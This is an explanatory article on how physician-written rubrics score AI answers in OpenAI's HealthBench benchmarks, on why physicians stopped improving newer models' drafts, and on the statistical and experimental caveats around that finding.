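# Why physicians stopped improving AI answers to health questions, and what that shows about expert-written answers and rubrics

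## What are expert answers and rubrics, and how does HealthBench use them?

HealthBench is a test of how well AI language models answer questions about health. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and released it in May 2025. Each of its 5,000 items is a conversation that ends with a message from the user. The model writes the next reply, which earns or loses points on a checklist that physicians wrote for that conversation. Older medical benchmarks mostly used multiple-choice questions from doctors' exams, and models had little room left to improve on them. Ethan Goh, a physician who heads an AI evaluation group at Stanford, said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that models scored close to 100% on those benchmarks.

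OpenAI also gave physicians the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians who could see answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved on them. When physicians could see answers from the April 2025 models, the answers they wrote scored about the same as the models' own.

Physicians also wrote the checklists, but writing a good answer is a different job from listing what a good answer needs. AI developers pay medical experts for both, and OpenAI's comparison used the checklists to measure the answers.

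### Expert answers

An expert answer is a physician's written reply to a health question. Developers use it as a training target, a grading key or a human baseline. It is only one of many acceptable replies. If a parent asks what to do about a toddler's three-day fever, for example, there are dozens of acceptable replies that differ in length, order and emphasis.

The simplest use of an expert answer is as a training target. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects questions with physicians' replies and adjusts the model until it becomes more likely to produce similar replies. One popular collection, HealthCareMagic-100k, has about 100,000 real exchanges from an online consultation service. But a model trained to imitate physicians also learns from their hurried or careless replies. Because of this risk, *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026)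 used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score the physicians' replies for harm and rewrite unsafe ones. Five licensed clinicians then checked 25,000 of the rewrites.

When an expert answer serves as a grading key, a person or a second model compares the new answer with it and gives a score, say from 1 to 10. This takes little work once the key exists. But the grade depends on one physician's choices, so a good answer that takes a different approach may lose marks, and there is no obvious way to recognize an answer that is better than the key.

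To use expert answers as a baseline, the developer asks physicians to answer the same questions as the model and compares the results. This doesn't require a grading key. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated those replies alongside the models'.

### Rubrics

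The expert could instead list what any decent answer to the parent must contain and avoid. The answer should ask the child's age if the parent left it out, name the signs that call for urgent care, and not recommend an adult dose. A rubric is a list like this in which each item, called a criterion, carries positive points if it describes something desirable or negative points if it describes something harmful. An answer either meets a criterion or does not, and a grader, which can be a person or a model, decides which.

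Rubrics are useful for testing because they show why a response scored low. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, contrast this with older training methods, which rely on a single number that makes it hard to tell why one response beat another. Yes/no questions also leave less room for graders' personal taste. Google Research says it uses yes/no rubrics mainly because they improve agreement between raters, though they require many more questions than the rating scales it started from.

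A rubric can take the place of a correct answer in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to one question, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, but medicine mostly lacks such a check. The usual workaround has been to train a second model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that such models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Their paper, *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposes using the rubric score as the reward instead. Physicians can then reward an answer that no physician has written, which isn't possible when a model is trained to imitate physicians' answers.

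*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) places rubrics on a range from generic principles ("be helpful, honest and harmless"), which take little effort to write but miss a lot, to criteria for a single conversation, which catch subtle errors but transfer badly to other conversations and take a lot of expert time. For the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians spent roughly 8 to 16 hours writing each case, which comes with 30 criteria, and other physicians spent 2 to 4 more hours reviewing it.

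Gunjal and colleagues came closest to directly comparing these uses of expertise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in several ways on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested each version on 1,000 others.

| What the training used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| A grader's 1–10 mark with no reference answer | 23.9% |
| A grader's 1–10 mark against a reference answer | 31.7% |
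| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitation did worst by a wide margin, but expert answers still have value, since the best result in the table came from criteria that a model derived from reference answers. The test somewhat favours the versions trained on rubrics, because it also used HealthBench rubrics. The imitation run differed from the others in both its training method and its material. The three-point gap between physicians' rubrics and a reference answer is suggestive at most, since it comes from one small model.

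### What HealthBench contains

Fierce Healthcare reports that OpenAI created the conversations partly with models and partly through adversarial testing, in which people probe a model for failures, and selected them for difficulty. They are not records of real patients. Some have a single message and others run over several turns. The user may be a layperson or a health professional.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government library of AI tests, lists the number of conversations on each theme. The largest theme is global health, with 1,097 conversations in which the advice has to fit local diseases and resources. Another 1,071 test how the model handles uncertainty, and 919 test whether it adjusts its language to the user's expertise. The rest concern missing information that the model should ask for (594), emergencies (482), work with health data such as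 notes and lab results (477), and how much detail to give (360).

Physicians wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for these conversations. Zheng and colleagues put the median at 11 per conversation. Most criteria belong to one conversation, but 34 are shared across many. These 34 describe behaviour on which physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies to emergency care, and 3,671 conversations include at least one of them. OpenAI also released a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations on which the models of the time did badly.

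Each criterion measures one of five qualities, called axes. The shares come from Inspect Evals, and the descriptions follow *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025).

| Axis | What the criterion asks | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the answer include everything important? | 39% |
| Accuracy | Is it correct, and open about weak evidence? | 33% |
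| Context awareness | Does it fit the user and setting, and ask when facts are missing? | 16% |
| Communication quality | Is it clear, well organised and at the right technical level? | 8% |
| Instruction following | Does it do what the user asked, within the limits of safety? | 4% |

These are shares of criteria, not points, so they show only roughly how much each one affects the total score. Still, completeness has the largest share and communication has a small one. A physician who answers correctly in three sentences, as many would in a message to a patient, fails to meet many of the criteria.

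### How an answer gets its score

HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model's task is "to provide the best possible response to the user's last message." Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then grades the response by deciding yes or no on each criterion separately. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians on these grades about as well as physicians agree with each other.

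Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* writes the rule out in full. For conversation $i$, let $w_{ij}$ be the points on criterion $j$, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The rubric score is then

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

The numerator adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative points. The denominator adds up all the positive points available. An answer meets a negative criterion when it does the bad thing the criterion describes.

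Suppose a hypothetical rubric has criteria worth +10, +5, +5 and −8. The positive points total 20, so an answer that meets the first two criteria and avoids the penalty earns 15 of 20, or 75%. If one bad sentence in the same answer triggers the penalty, the score falls by more than half, to 7 of 20 (15 − 8), or 35%. An answer reaches 100% only if it meets all three positive criteria and avoids the penalty.

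Real rubrics can be harsher. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a medical assistant and tested their own product, print part of a conversation from the Hard subset. A clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The criteria they show are these:

- tells the user within the first sentence or two to call for emergency help (+10)
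- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure (+7)
- recommends clotting-factor replacement with a specific dose (+8)

The assistant mentioned fluids, recommended clotting factor without a dose, and never told the user to call for help. It scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25 points on these four criteria, or −12%. Leaving out the call for help counted twice, once as 10 points not earned and once as 10 points lost.

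A single conversation can therefore have a negative score. HealthBench calculates the overall score by averaging all the conversation scores, with equal weight regardless of rubric length, and then limiting the average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues instead raise each negative score to zero before averaging, which makes a weak set of answers look better than it would under the standard rule, so their figures are not strictly comparable with OpenAI's.

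The formula also lets an answer's strengths offset its weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues list this among several differences between HealthBench and their own benchmark, where an answer gets no credit until it meets 10 of the 30 criteria. They based that threshold on how physicians scored. Hospital doctors answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers, which met 34% of the criteria on average, or about 10 of 30. Evidently, at least in that benchmark, physicians list much more in a rubric than other physicians put into an answer.

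Models also fall well short of full marks. The Decoder reports that when HealthBench came out, the best model was OpenAI's o3, which scored 0.60, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the Hard subset, o3 scored only 0.32. A score of 0.60 means that the average answer earned 60% of the points its rubric offered, after penalties, not that six in ten answers were right.

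## What did the physicians do, and what changed between 2024 and 2025?

OpenAI asked physicians to reply to HealthBench conversations. Some wrote without seeing any AI output (unassisted physicians). Others first saw answers from OpenAI's models and could edit these model drafts or write a new reply (assisted physicians). OpenAI did this with two sets of drafts, one from its September 2024 models and one from its April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1. It then compared the rubric scores of the physicians' replies with those of the drafts alone.

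This account is based on OpenAI's announcements and on reports by news outlets and a law firm, not on OpenAI's technical paper. The reports agree on the broad result but leave out most of the details needed to judge it, including each group's average score, the number of physicians and conversations in each group, any confidence intervals, and the instructions the physicians received.

### The results of the two rounds

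Assisted physicians improved on the older drafts, and The Decoder reports that unassisted physicians scored lower than both.

Other reports are less precise. Digital Health Insights' *OpenAI creates HealthBench, a tool to evaluate healthcare AI chat models* (2025) says that physician-written responses beat those written by 2024 AI models. If The Decoder has the order right, that is true only of physicians who had seen drafts. *HealthBench* (2025), by the law firm Epstein Becker & Green in the National Law Review, does distinguish the two groups, saying that physicians could improve older models' responses but that without AI they did worse than the most advanced models. It doesn't say how unassisted physicians compared with the older drafts, so The Decoder is the only source for that part of the ranking.

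The physicians' advantage disappeared with the newer drafts. Digital Health Insights says their responses were "no longer significantly better" than the models'. The Decoder goes further, saying GPT-4.1 and o3 outperformed physicians. OpenAI, quoted by HTN, says models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark." These accounts are consistent if the new models beat unassisted physicians and roughly tied with assisted ones.

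| Answers compared | Which scored higher |
|---|---|
| Unassisted physicians and September 2024 drafts | The drafts |
| Assisted physicians and September 2024 drafts | The physicians |
| Unassisted physicians and April 2025 drafts | The drafts |
| Assisted physicians and April 2025 drafts | Neither clearly |

Even less information is available about results on the five axes. The Decoder reprints a bar chart from OpenAI. According to its caption, GPT-4.1 and o3 "match or exceed" physician responses on all five. The caption gives no values and doesn't specify whether those physicians had seen drafts.

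The gap between the physicians' answers and the drafts shrank between the rounds, but that doesn't mean that physicians got worse. The drafts got better. On the whole benchmark, o3 scored nearly twice as high as the GPT-4o of August 2024. A physician who only matched an o3 draft may well have produced a higher-scoring answer than one who improved an older draft.

Two examples from Digital Health Insights suggest why that gap might shrink. In one, a user asked whether a certain medication prevents viral infections, and the model's answer scored 4% on its rubric. It gave no evidence, did not mention that experts disagree about the drug, and left out possible interactions with other medicines. A physician could fix these omissions in a few sentences. In the other, a user had found an older neighbour unresponsive on the ground. The answer opened with clear advice to call emergency services and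 scored 77%, so a physician would have much less to add. Digital Health Insights doesn't say which models wrote these answers or whether any physician edited them.

Follow-up questions may be another case. Karan Singhal, who leads health AI at OpenAI, said in an early 2026 interview (The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*) that ChatGPT at first almost never asked them in health conversations and now asks them much more often. If the older drafts rarely included questions about missing information, a physician could have gained points by adding one in the conversations that test for it.

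### What "could not improve" means

The finding is about the rubric score of the physician's version minus that of the draft, averaged over all the conversations. This average was above zero for the older drafts but not, or not clearly, for the newer ones.

This does not show that the physicians approved of the drafts. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI asked them whether they would send a draft to a patient unchanged. A physician could think a draft was dangerous, rewrite it completely, and end up with the same score.

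It also doesn't prove that the two sets of answers were equally good, even by the rubric's own standard. A comparison can fail to find a difference because there is none, or because it is too small or too noisy to detect one. To tell these apart we need a confidence interval, which is the range of true average differences that fit the data reasonably well. If the conversations are independent of each other, the usual 95% interval is approximately

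$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences (how much they vary from one conversation to the next) and $n$ is the number of conversations.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average difference is exactly zero and the standard deviation is 25 percentage points. With 100 conversations, the interval runs from −4.9 to +4.9 points, so the study could not rule out that physicians were making the drafts almost five points better or worse. With 1,000 conversations, the interval narrows to between −1.5 and +1.5 points. To claim that the answers are equivalent, OpenAI would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as two points either way, and then show that the whole interval lies inside that margin. Only the larger study would meet this standard, although both found an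 average difference of zero.

The interval would be even wider if each physician edited many conversations, because fifty answers from one physician are weaker evidence about physicians in general than fifty answers from fifty physicians.

Digital Health Insights reports no statistical test, so "no longer significantly better" may mean that a test found no difference, or "significantly" may have its everyday sense.

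The physicians' contribution was detectable in 2024 and undetectable in 2025, but that doesn't show that it fell. Suppose physicians gained 4 points in the first round and 2 in the second, each with a margin of error of 3 points. Only the first gain is distinguishable from zero. Yet if the rounds are independent, the drop between them is 2 points with a margin of error of about 4.2, so there may have been no real drop. To show that something changed, OpenAI would need to compare the two gains directly. The actual gains may have been far enough apart for this not to matter, but the reports give no numbers to check.

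### Four ways to end up with no gain

If the average difference in 2025 really was close to zero, at least four explanations are possible, and they have very different implications for what physicians can contribute.

The simplest explanation is that physicians left the newer drafts alone. An unchanged draft gets the same score, apart from any inconsistency in the grader. Physicians may have thought a draft was excellent, been in a hurry, or been unsure that their changes would help. The reports don't include the number of drafts returned unchanged. Physicians changed the older drafts enough to raise their scores, so a general unwillingness to edit can't be the whole explanation. But they may have edited the newer drafts less because these were fluent and had fewer obvious mistakes, even where there was still something to fix.

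Another possibility is that the physicians made many changes, and the gains and losses cancelled out. This can happen within a single answer. Suppose the rubric for the parent's question in the previous section, about a toddler's three-day fever, has four criteria worth 5 points each. The draft meets three of them, but it also includes the false claim that antibiotics shorten most fevers, which no criterion covers. A physician adds advice to see a doctor, deletes the false claim, and cuts a paragraph of explanation to keep the reply short.

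| Criterion | Model draft | Physician's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Lists signs that call for urgent care (+5) | 5 | 5 |
| Explains how to dose fever medicine by weight (+5) | 5 | 5 |
| Explains why fever itself is usually harmless (+5) | 5 | 0 |
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the child (+5) | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **15 of 20** | **15 of 20** |

Adding the referral gains 5 points, leaving out the explanation loses 5, and deleting the false claim about antibiotics changes nothing, so both versions score 75%. Even so, most physicians would probably prefer the edited version, because the parent now knows to have the child examined and is no longer misinformed about antibiotics.

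Gains and losses can also cancel out across conversations. Because HealthBench weights every conversation equally, an edit that adds 20 points to an answer in an emergency and one that takes 20 points off a chatty answer about vitamins average out to zero.

The chart of the five axes partly tests this. If physicians had made the drafts more accurate but less complete, they should have scored higher than the models on accuracy, but according to the caption they didn't score higher on any axis. That is evidence against a trade between axes, if the chart includes assisted physicians. There could still have been trades within an axis. In the fever example, the referral and the explanation could both be completeness criteria, and then the completeness score wouldn't change either.

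The deleted sentence about antibiotics suggests another explanation, that physicians made improvements no criterion covers. A false statement lowers the score only if a criterion covers it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Of the 41,180 criteria, 28,962 described content that an answer should include and 12,218 described content that it should avoid, or about three and a half things to avoid per answer. A reply of several hundred words can go wrong in many more ways. Some criteria are broad enough to catch mistakes that nobody foresaw, so the count makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Still, physicians who mainly remove errors will often not raise the score.

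Adding one criterion can change whether an edit counts as an improvement. If the fever rubric had included a penalty of 5 points for misleading claims about antibiotics, the draft would have scored 10 of 20 and the edited version 15, an improvement of 25 percentage points. A physician also loses no points for introducing a mistake that no criterion covers.

The last explanation is that there was nothing left to improve. By the rubrics' standard this is hard to believe, because o3's overall score was 0.60. The data OpenAI released also provide some indirect evidence, since they include an "ideal" answer for some conversations. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade 1,281 of these answers, all to single questions in English from people who were not health professionals. Counting only positive criteria and weighting them equally, they found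 that even these "ideal" answers left many criteria unmet, with 77% meeting fewer than three quarters of them. DeLucia and colleagues don't say who wrote the answers or whether the writers had seen drafts, so this result can't replace the missing scores of the assisted physicians.

More plausibly, there was nothing left that these physicians would have wanted to change. The hospital doctors' low scores on ClinConsensus suggest that a physician may consider a reply finished when the rubric still lists several more things it could include.

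These explanations can all be true at once, for different conversations. A list of the score differences for each conversation would help tell them apart. If physicians mostly left the drafts alone, nearly all the differences would be zero. If gains and losses cancelled across conversations, there would be large differences in both directions. Someone would have to read the edits to find gains and losses that cancelled within an answer, or improvements that no criterion counts, because both can leave the score unchanged.

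### What else may have differed between the rounds

The reports don't establish that only the models changed between the two rounds. The dates are also a little unclear, because The Decoder gives September 2024 as the date of the tests, not the models.

Different physicians may have taken part in the two rounds, which could account for some of the change. Singhal said in the same interview that a cohort of about 260 had worked with OpenAI for roughly two years, but he did not say which of them took part in the editing comparison, or whether the same people took part in both rounds. If they were the same people, they had gained experience in the meantime. That could have made them better at finding a draft's weaknesses but also more willing to trust the models, so its effect on the result is unclear.

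It would help to know how much physicians differ from each other and how much one physician varies from day to day, but HealthBench's public data only partly show this. They include physicians' judgments on whether model answers met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 94.1% of these cases had exactly two physician graders, so when the two disagreed, there was no majority to show which of them was unusual. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences between physicians from day-to-day inconsistency. These judgments also concern grading, while the editing comparison depended on writing.

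The cohort may also have influenced the models. According to The Cognitive Revolution's interview, some of these physicians compared model outputs and looked for failures, and a smaller group of close advisers helped turn the cohort's views into tests and training data. Singhal did not say how much of this work had reached o3 and GPT-4.1. If much of it had, the newer drafts may already have contained what these physicians tended to add. Their expertise would still have mattered, but it would have entered the answers earlier, through training, and been counted as the model's contribution in the comparison.

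The reports also don't say which conversations the physicians answered or whether both rounds used the same ones. If the first round included more conversations where the drafts had obvious mistakes, physicians would have had more to fix, however good the models were in general.

How OpenAI presented the drafts could also matter. OpenAI doesn't say in its reports how many drafts each physician saw for a conversation. A physician who sees several will beat the average draft just by returning the best one unchanged. This advantage shrinks as the drafts become more similar in quality, so newer models could reduce the physicians' apparent contribution just by being more consistent. OpenAI also doesn't say how long the physicians had, although it gave them unlimited time in a later comparison.

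One certain difference between the rounds is that GPT-4.1, which is also HealthBench's grader, wrote some of the newer drafts but none of the September 2024 ones.

The unassisted physicians' answers could have served as a check on several of these possibilities, but it isn't clear from the reports whether OpenAI collected new ones in 2025 or reused those from 2024. If it collected new answers and they scored about the same as the old ones, that would suggest that the physicians and conversations were broadly similar in both rounds, and would strengthen the case that better drafts made the difference. Reused answers wouldn't show whether anything else had changed.

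## Did the physicians have enough time, expertise and reason to do better?

The physicians may have been able to improve the April 2025 drafts but lacked the time, knowledge or incentive. If so, their scores reflect their working conditions more than what physicians can contribute.

Several conditions could have kept the physicians from improving the answers. A careful reply to an unusual question can take half an hour of reading, and a physician with ten minutes will write what comes to mind. A flat fee per reply rewards finishing quickly. A cardiologist may answer a question about a toddler's fever less well than the model does. Most physicians also have little practice writing chat replies. In a consultation they can ask follow-up questions, so they rarely have to cover every possibility in one message. A physician who reads a draft first may also anchor on it, that is, treat it as the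 starting point and change too little.

Instructions also affect what clinicians write. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) used clinicians' replies to patient messages as a standard for judging AI drafts. The clinicians received $50 for every ten replies, an estimated hour of work. The instructions asked what they would include if they had unlimited time, and provided a separate text box for each theme, including one for a backup plan and warning signs. A clinician who sees that box will probably list some warning signs, but might not think to do so when facing a blank page, and would then lose points on a rubric that includes them.

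### What the 2025 reports let us check

The reports on the 2025 comparison omit the physicians' pay, their time limit, and whether OpenAI matched questions to their specialties. OpenAI says its network of physicians covers 26 specialties, so without matching, many of them would have answered questions outside their own field.

The physicians improved on the September 2024 drafts, which rules out a general lack of effort. If their pay, time and expertise were the same in both rounds, none of these alone can explain why the gain disappeared.

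But the same amount of effort achieves less when the draft is better. Suppose an older draft about the toddler's fever leaves out when to see a doctor, which a physician notices within a minute. A newer draft includes that advice but lacks a warning about another medicine the child takes, which the physician would have to look up. Someone who spends five minutes on each draft will improve only the older one. This version of the effort explanation fits both rounds, and the obvious test is to give physicians better conditions.

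### Specialists with unlimited time

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark for the questions that clinicians, not patients, bring to an AI system. Physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics, which cover patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians working without AI also wrote answers to serve as a baseline. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* quotes OpenAI as saying that these physicians worked on tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access.

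The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores.

| Who answered | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | – |
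| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

The physicians tied with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and beat xAI's Grok 4.20 by more than 7 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the ordinary version of GPT-5.4 beat them by 3 to 4 points. The only model far ahead was GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT for medical professionals that OpenAI launched on the same day. All these scores come from a set of conversations in which OpenAI deliberately over-represented the hardest ones by a factor of 3.5.

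The smaller gaps may be partly noise. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) counts 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria in the benchmark, or about two criteria per conversation, compared with a median of 11 in the original HealthBench. With so few criteria, meeting or missing one can change a conversation's score by half or more. The reports give no confidence intervals. If the difference between a physician's score and a model's has a standard deviation of 50 points across conversations, the formula in the previous section gives a margin of about 4.3 points either way. The physicians' 4.4-point deficit against GPT-5.4 would then barely exceed the margin, and their 3.3-point deficit against Claude Opus 4.7 would fall within it. The 15-point gap to ChatGPT for Clinicians would still be far too large to be noise.

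The physicians' wording of the criteria also affects the scores. Some criteria award full points for "at least one of the following". If such a criterion is worth 6 points and lists three warning signs, an answer that includes one sign gets all 6. Dixit and Hosseini split each of these into separate criteria, so that the same answer would get 2 points. They also split criteria that require "all of the following", which allows partial credit. When they regraded the answers of six models, the scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, and the models stayed in the same order. They didn't regrade the physicians' answers. A brief answer that includes one item from each list benefits from the original wording, so splitting the criteria might lower physicians' scores more than it lowered the models'. But a brief answer that includes most of an "all of the following"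 list would gain from splitting. Either way, decisions about wording could account for a gap of 3 or 4 points.

These results weaken the effort explanation for unassisted physicians, because specialists who could take as long as they liked and look things up still didn't beat the better models. Measuring how much the extra time helped would require a second group of physicians who answered the same questions in a hurry, and the reports don't mention one. The physicians' scores on the original HealthBench can't be used for this comparison because the questions and rubrics are different.

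The physicians also may not have used the unlimited time OpenAI allowed. A physician who earns a fixed amount per reply might stop after ten minutes. The reports don't include how the physicians were paid or how long they spent, so they may have lacked an incentive to keep working even though they were allowed to.

One result suggests the physicians may not have made full use of the web. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* describes 355 examples for which three physicians each independently specified the sources an answer should cite. ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than the human physicians did. This may only show that physicians don't usually put citations in their replies. But ChatGPT for Clinicians includes a search tool for medical literature, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher in that product than on its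 own. If much of that gain came from searching, physicians might also have done better by searching more thoroughly. The Decoder cautions that it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

### How newer models compare with the same physicians

Newer models have moved further ahead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, lists these scores on HealthBench Professional:

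| Model | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

The six scores are roughly comparable. All are adjusted for answer length. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, using GPT-5.4 as the grader, and says it followed the benchmark's intended procedure. However, each score is the model's best at any effort setting, and when Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Claude Opus 5.

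Scores from other sources don't belong in the same table. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a self-reported score of 66.0 for Claude Fable 5 on its *HealthBench Professional* page. That is 5 points higher than the score OpenAI found and would put the model ahead of GPT-6 Astra. LLM Reference, a similar site, warns that OpenAI's scores are not comparable with those in Anthropic's system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models.

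It is less clear whether the physicians' 43.7 is comparable. LLM Reference treats the length-adjusted score as the standard one for this benchmark, so the April scores are probably adjusted, but the press reports from April don't mention it. If the scores aren't adjusted, and the physicians wrote shorter answers than the models, adjusting for length would narrow the gap. The adjustment would have to be large to close it, though, because even Gemini 3.8 Flash scored more than 8 points higher than the physicians.

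OpenAI's September page has no new physician baseline. The physicians who roughly matched several leading models in April would be well behind all six of these models, assuming the scoring is the same and physicians would do no better today.

### Physicians judging physicians

Both versions of HealthBench use rubrics, so a physician can lose points for leaving out something that a colleague reading the answer would never think was missing. In the June 2026 comparison, OpenAI instead had a panel of physicians judge the answers directly. The physicians who wrote replies again had unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and they responded to health conversations that OpenAI calls representative. The panel judged 3,500 responses, including answers from several generations of models, on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and how much they would help someone make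 a health decision.

The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users of ChatGPT, above both the physicians and the older models on all of these criteria. This is stronger evidence than another rubric score would be, because it shows that the physicians' disadvantage doesn't depend on checklists. If the conversations were representative, the disadvantage doesn't depend on unusually difficult questions either.

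Still, OpenAI doesn't give any scores in its post or say how large the difference was. It also doesn't give the number of conversations, and the 3,500 reviewed responses could come from far fewer questions, since physicians and several models answered each one. OpenAI doesn't say whether the physicians answered questions in their own specialty, as they did in April, or whether the reviewers knew which answers came from a model. Even without labels, a physician who has read many ChatGPT answers can often recognise one, and may have come to expect other answers to look the same.

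The panel also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often than the physicians missed warning signs or a needed referral, failed to ask for missing information, or gave advice that didn't fit the local healthcare system. Most physicians know that a feverish toddler with a stiff neck needs urgent care. If they leave this out of a reply when they have unlimited time, the most likely reason is that they aren't used to writing it down or don't think this parent needs to hear it. So of the original explanations, lack of practice with chat replies fits the June comparison best. It would also be cheap to test by giving physicians some training, or a set of text boxes like those in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, and checking whether the panel's ratings go up.

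### Would they have improved a newer draft?

In both 2026 comparisons, physicians wrote their answers from scratch. Physicians who saw the April 2025 drafts could not improve them, and this is the result that needs explaining. The reports on HealthBench Professional and OpenAI's June post don't describe physicians editing drafts from newer models, and it is unclear whether anyone has run that study since.

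A physician who writes a worse answer than the model may still be able to improve the model's answer. Suppose a rubric has four criteria worth 5 points each. The model's answer meets the first three and scores 15 of 20. A physician working alone writes an answer that meets the first and fourth, and scores 10. If the physician adds what the fourth criterion requires to the model's answer, it scores 20. The physician scored lower alone because they left out two things the model's answer included, even though they knew the one thing it lacked.

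A physician might fail to make that addition because the draft already seems good enough. Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had physician advisers test it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work, and according to Fierce Healthcare they rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. The same product earned only 59% of the points on HealthBench Professional. The two tests differ a lot in how difficult their conversations are, but also in how demanding their standards are. A physician who asks whether a draft is safe and accurate will leave nearly all drafts alone, while one who asks what else a specialist would want to see will find more to improve. The 2025 reports don't specify which of these questions OpenAI asked its physicians.

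Anchoring could have the same effect. A physician who would have thought of the fourth point when starting from a blank page might miss it after reading a fluent draft that seems complete. Anchoring can also raise the score, because OpenAI's drafts scored higher than unassisted physicians in both rounds. But a physician who always defers to the draft can't improve on it.

The closest evidence comes from a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). In it, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, 4 of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before "sending" it, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. All but one sent at least one reply that still contained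 an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Most of the physicians therefore missed definite improvements that they had the opportunity to make. Anchoring could explain this, but so could haste, since someone working quickly through 18 messages may overlook a mistake whoever wrote it.

An experiment with radiologists separates these explanations better, because it compares the same people with good and bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

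| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped the radiologists, but even the very experienced group lost almost 37 percentage points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often. If OpenAI's physicians were working outside their specialties, anchoring would have been a bigger problem for them. The radiologists' initial run of correct suggestions may also have a parallel in OpenAI's study, because physicians who had watched the models improve for months had good reason to trust the newer drafts.

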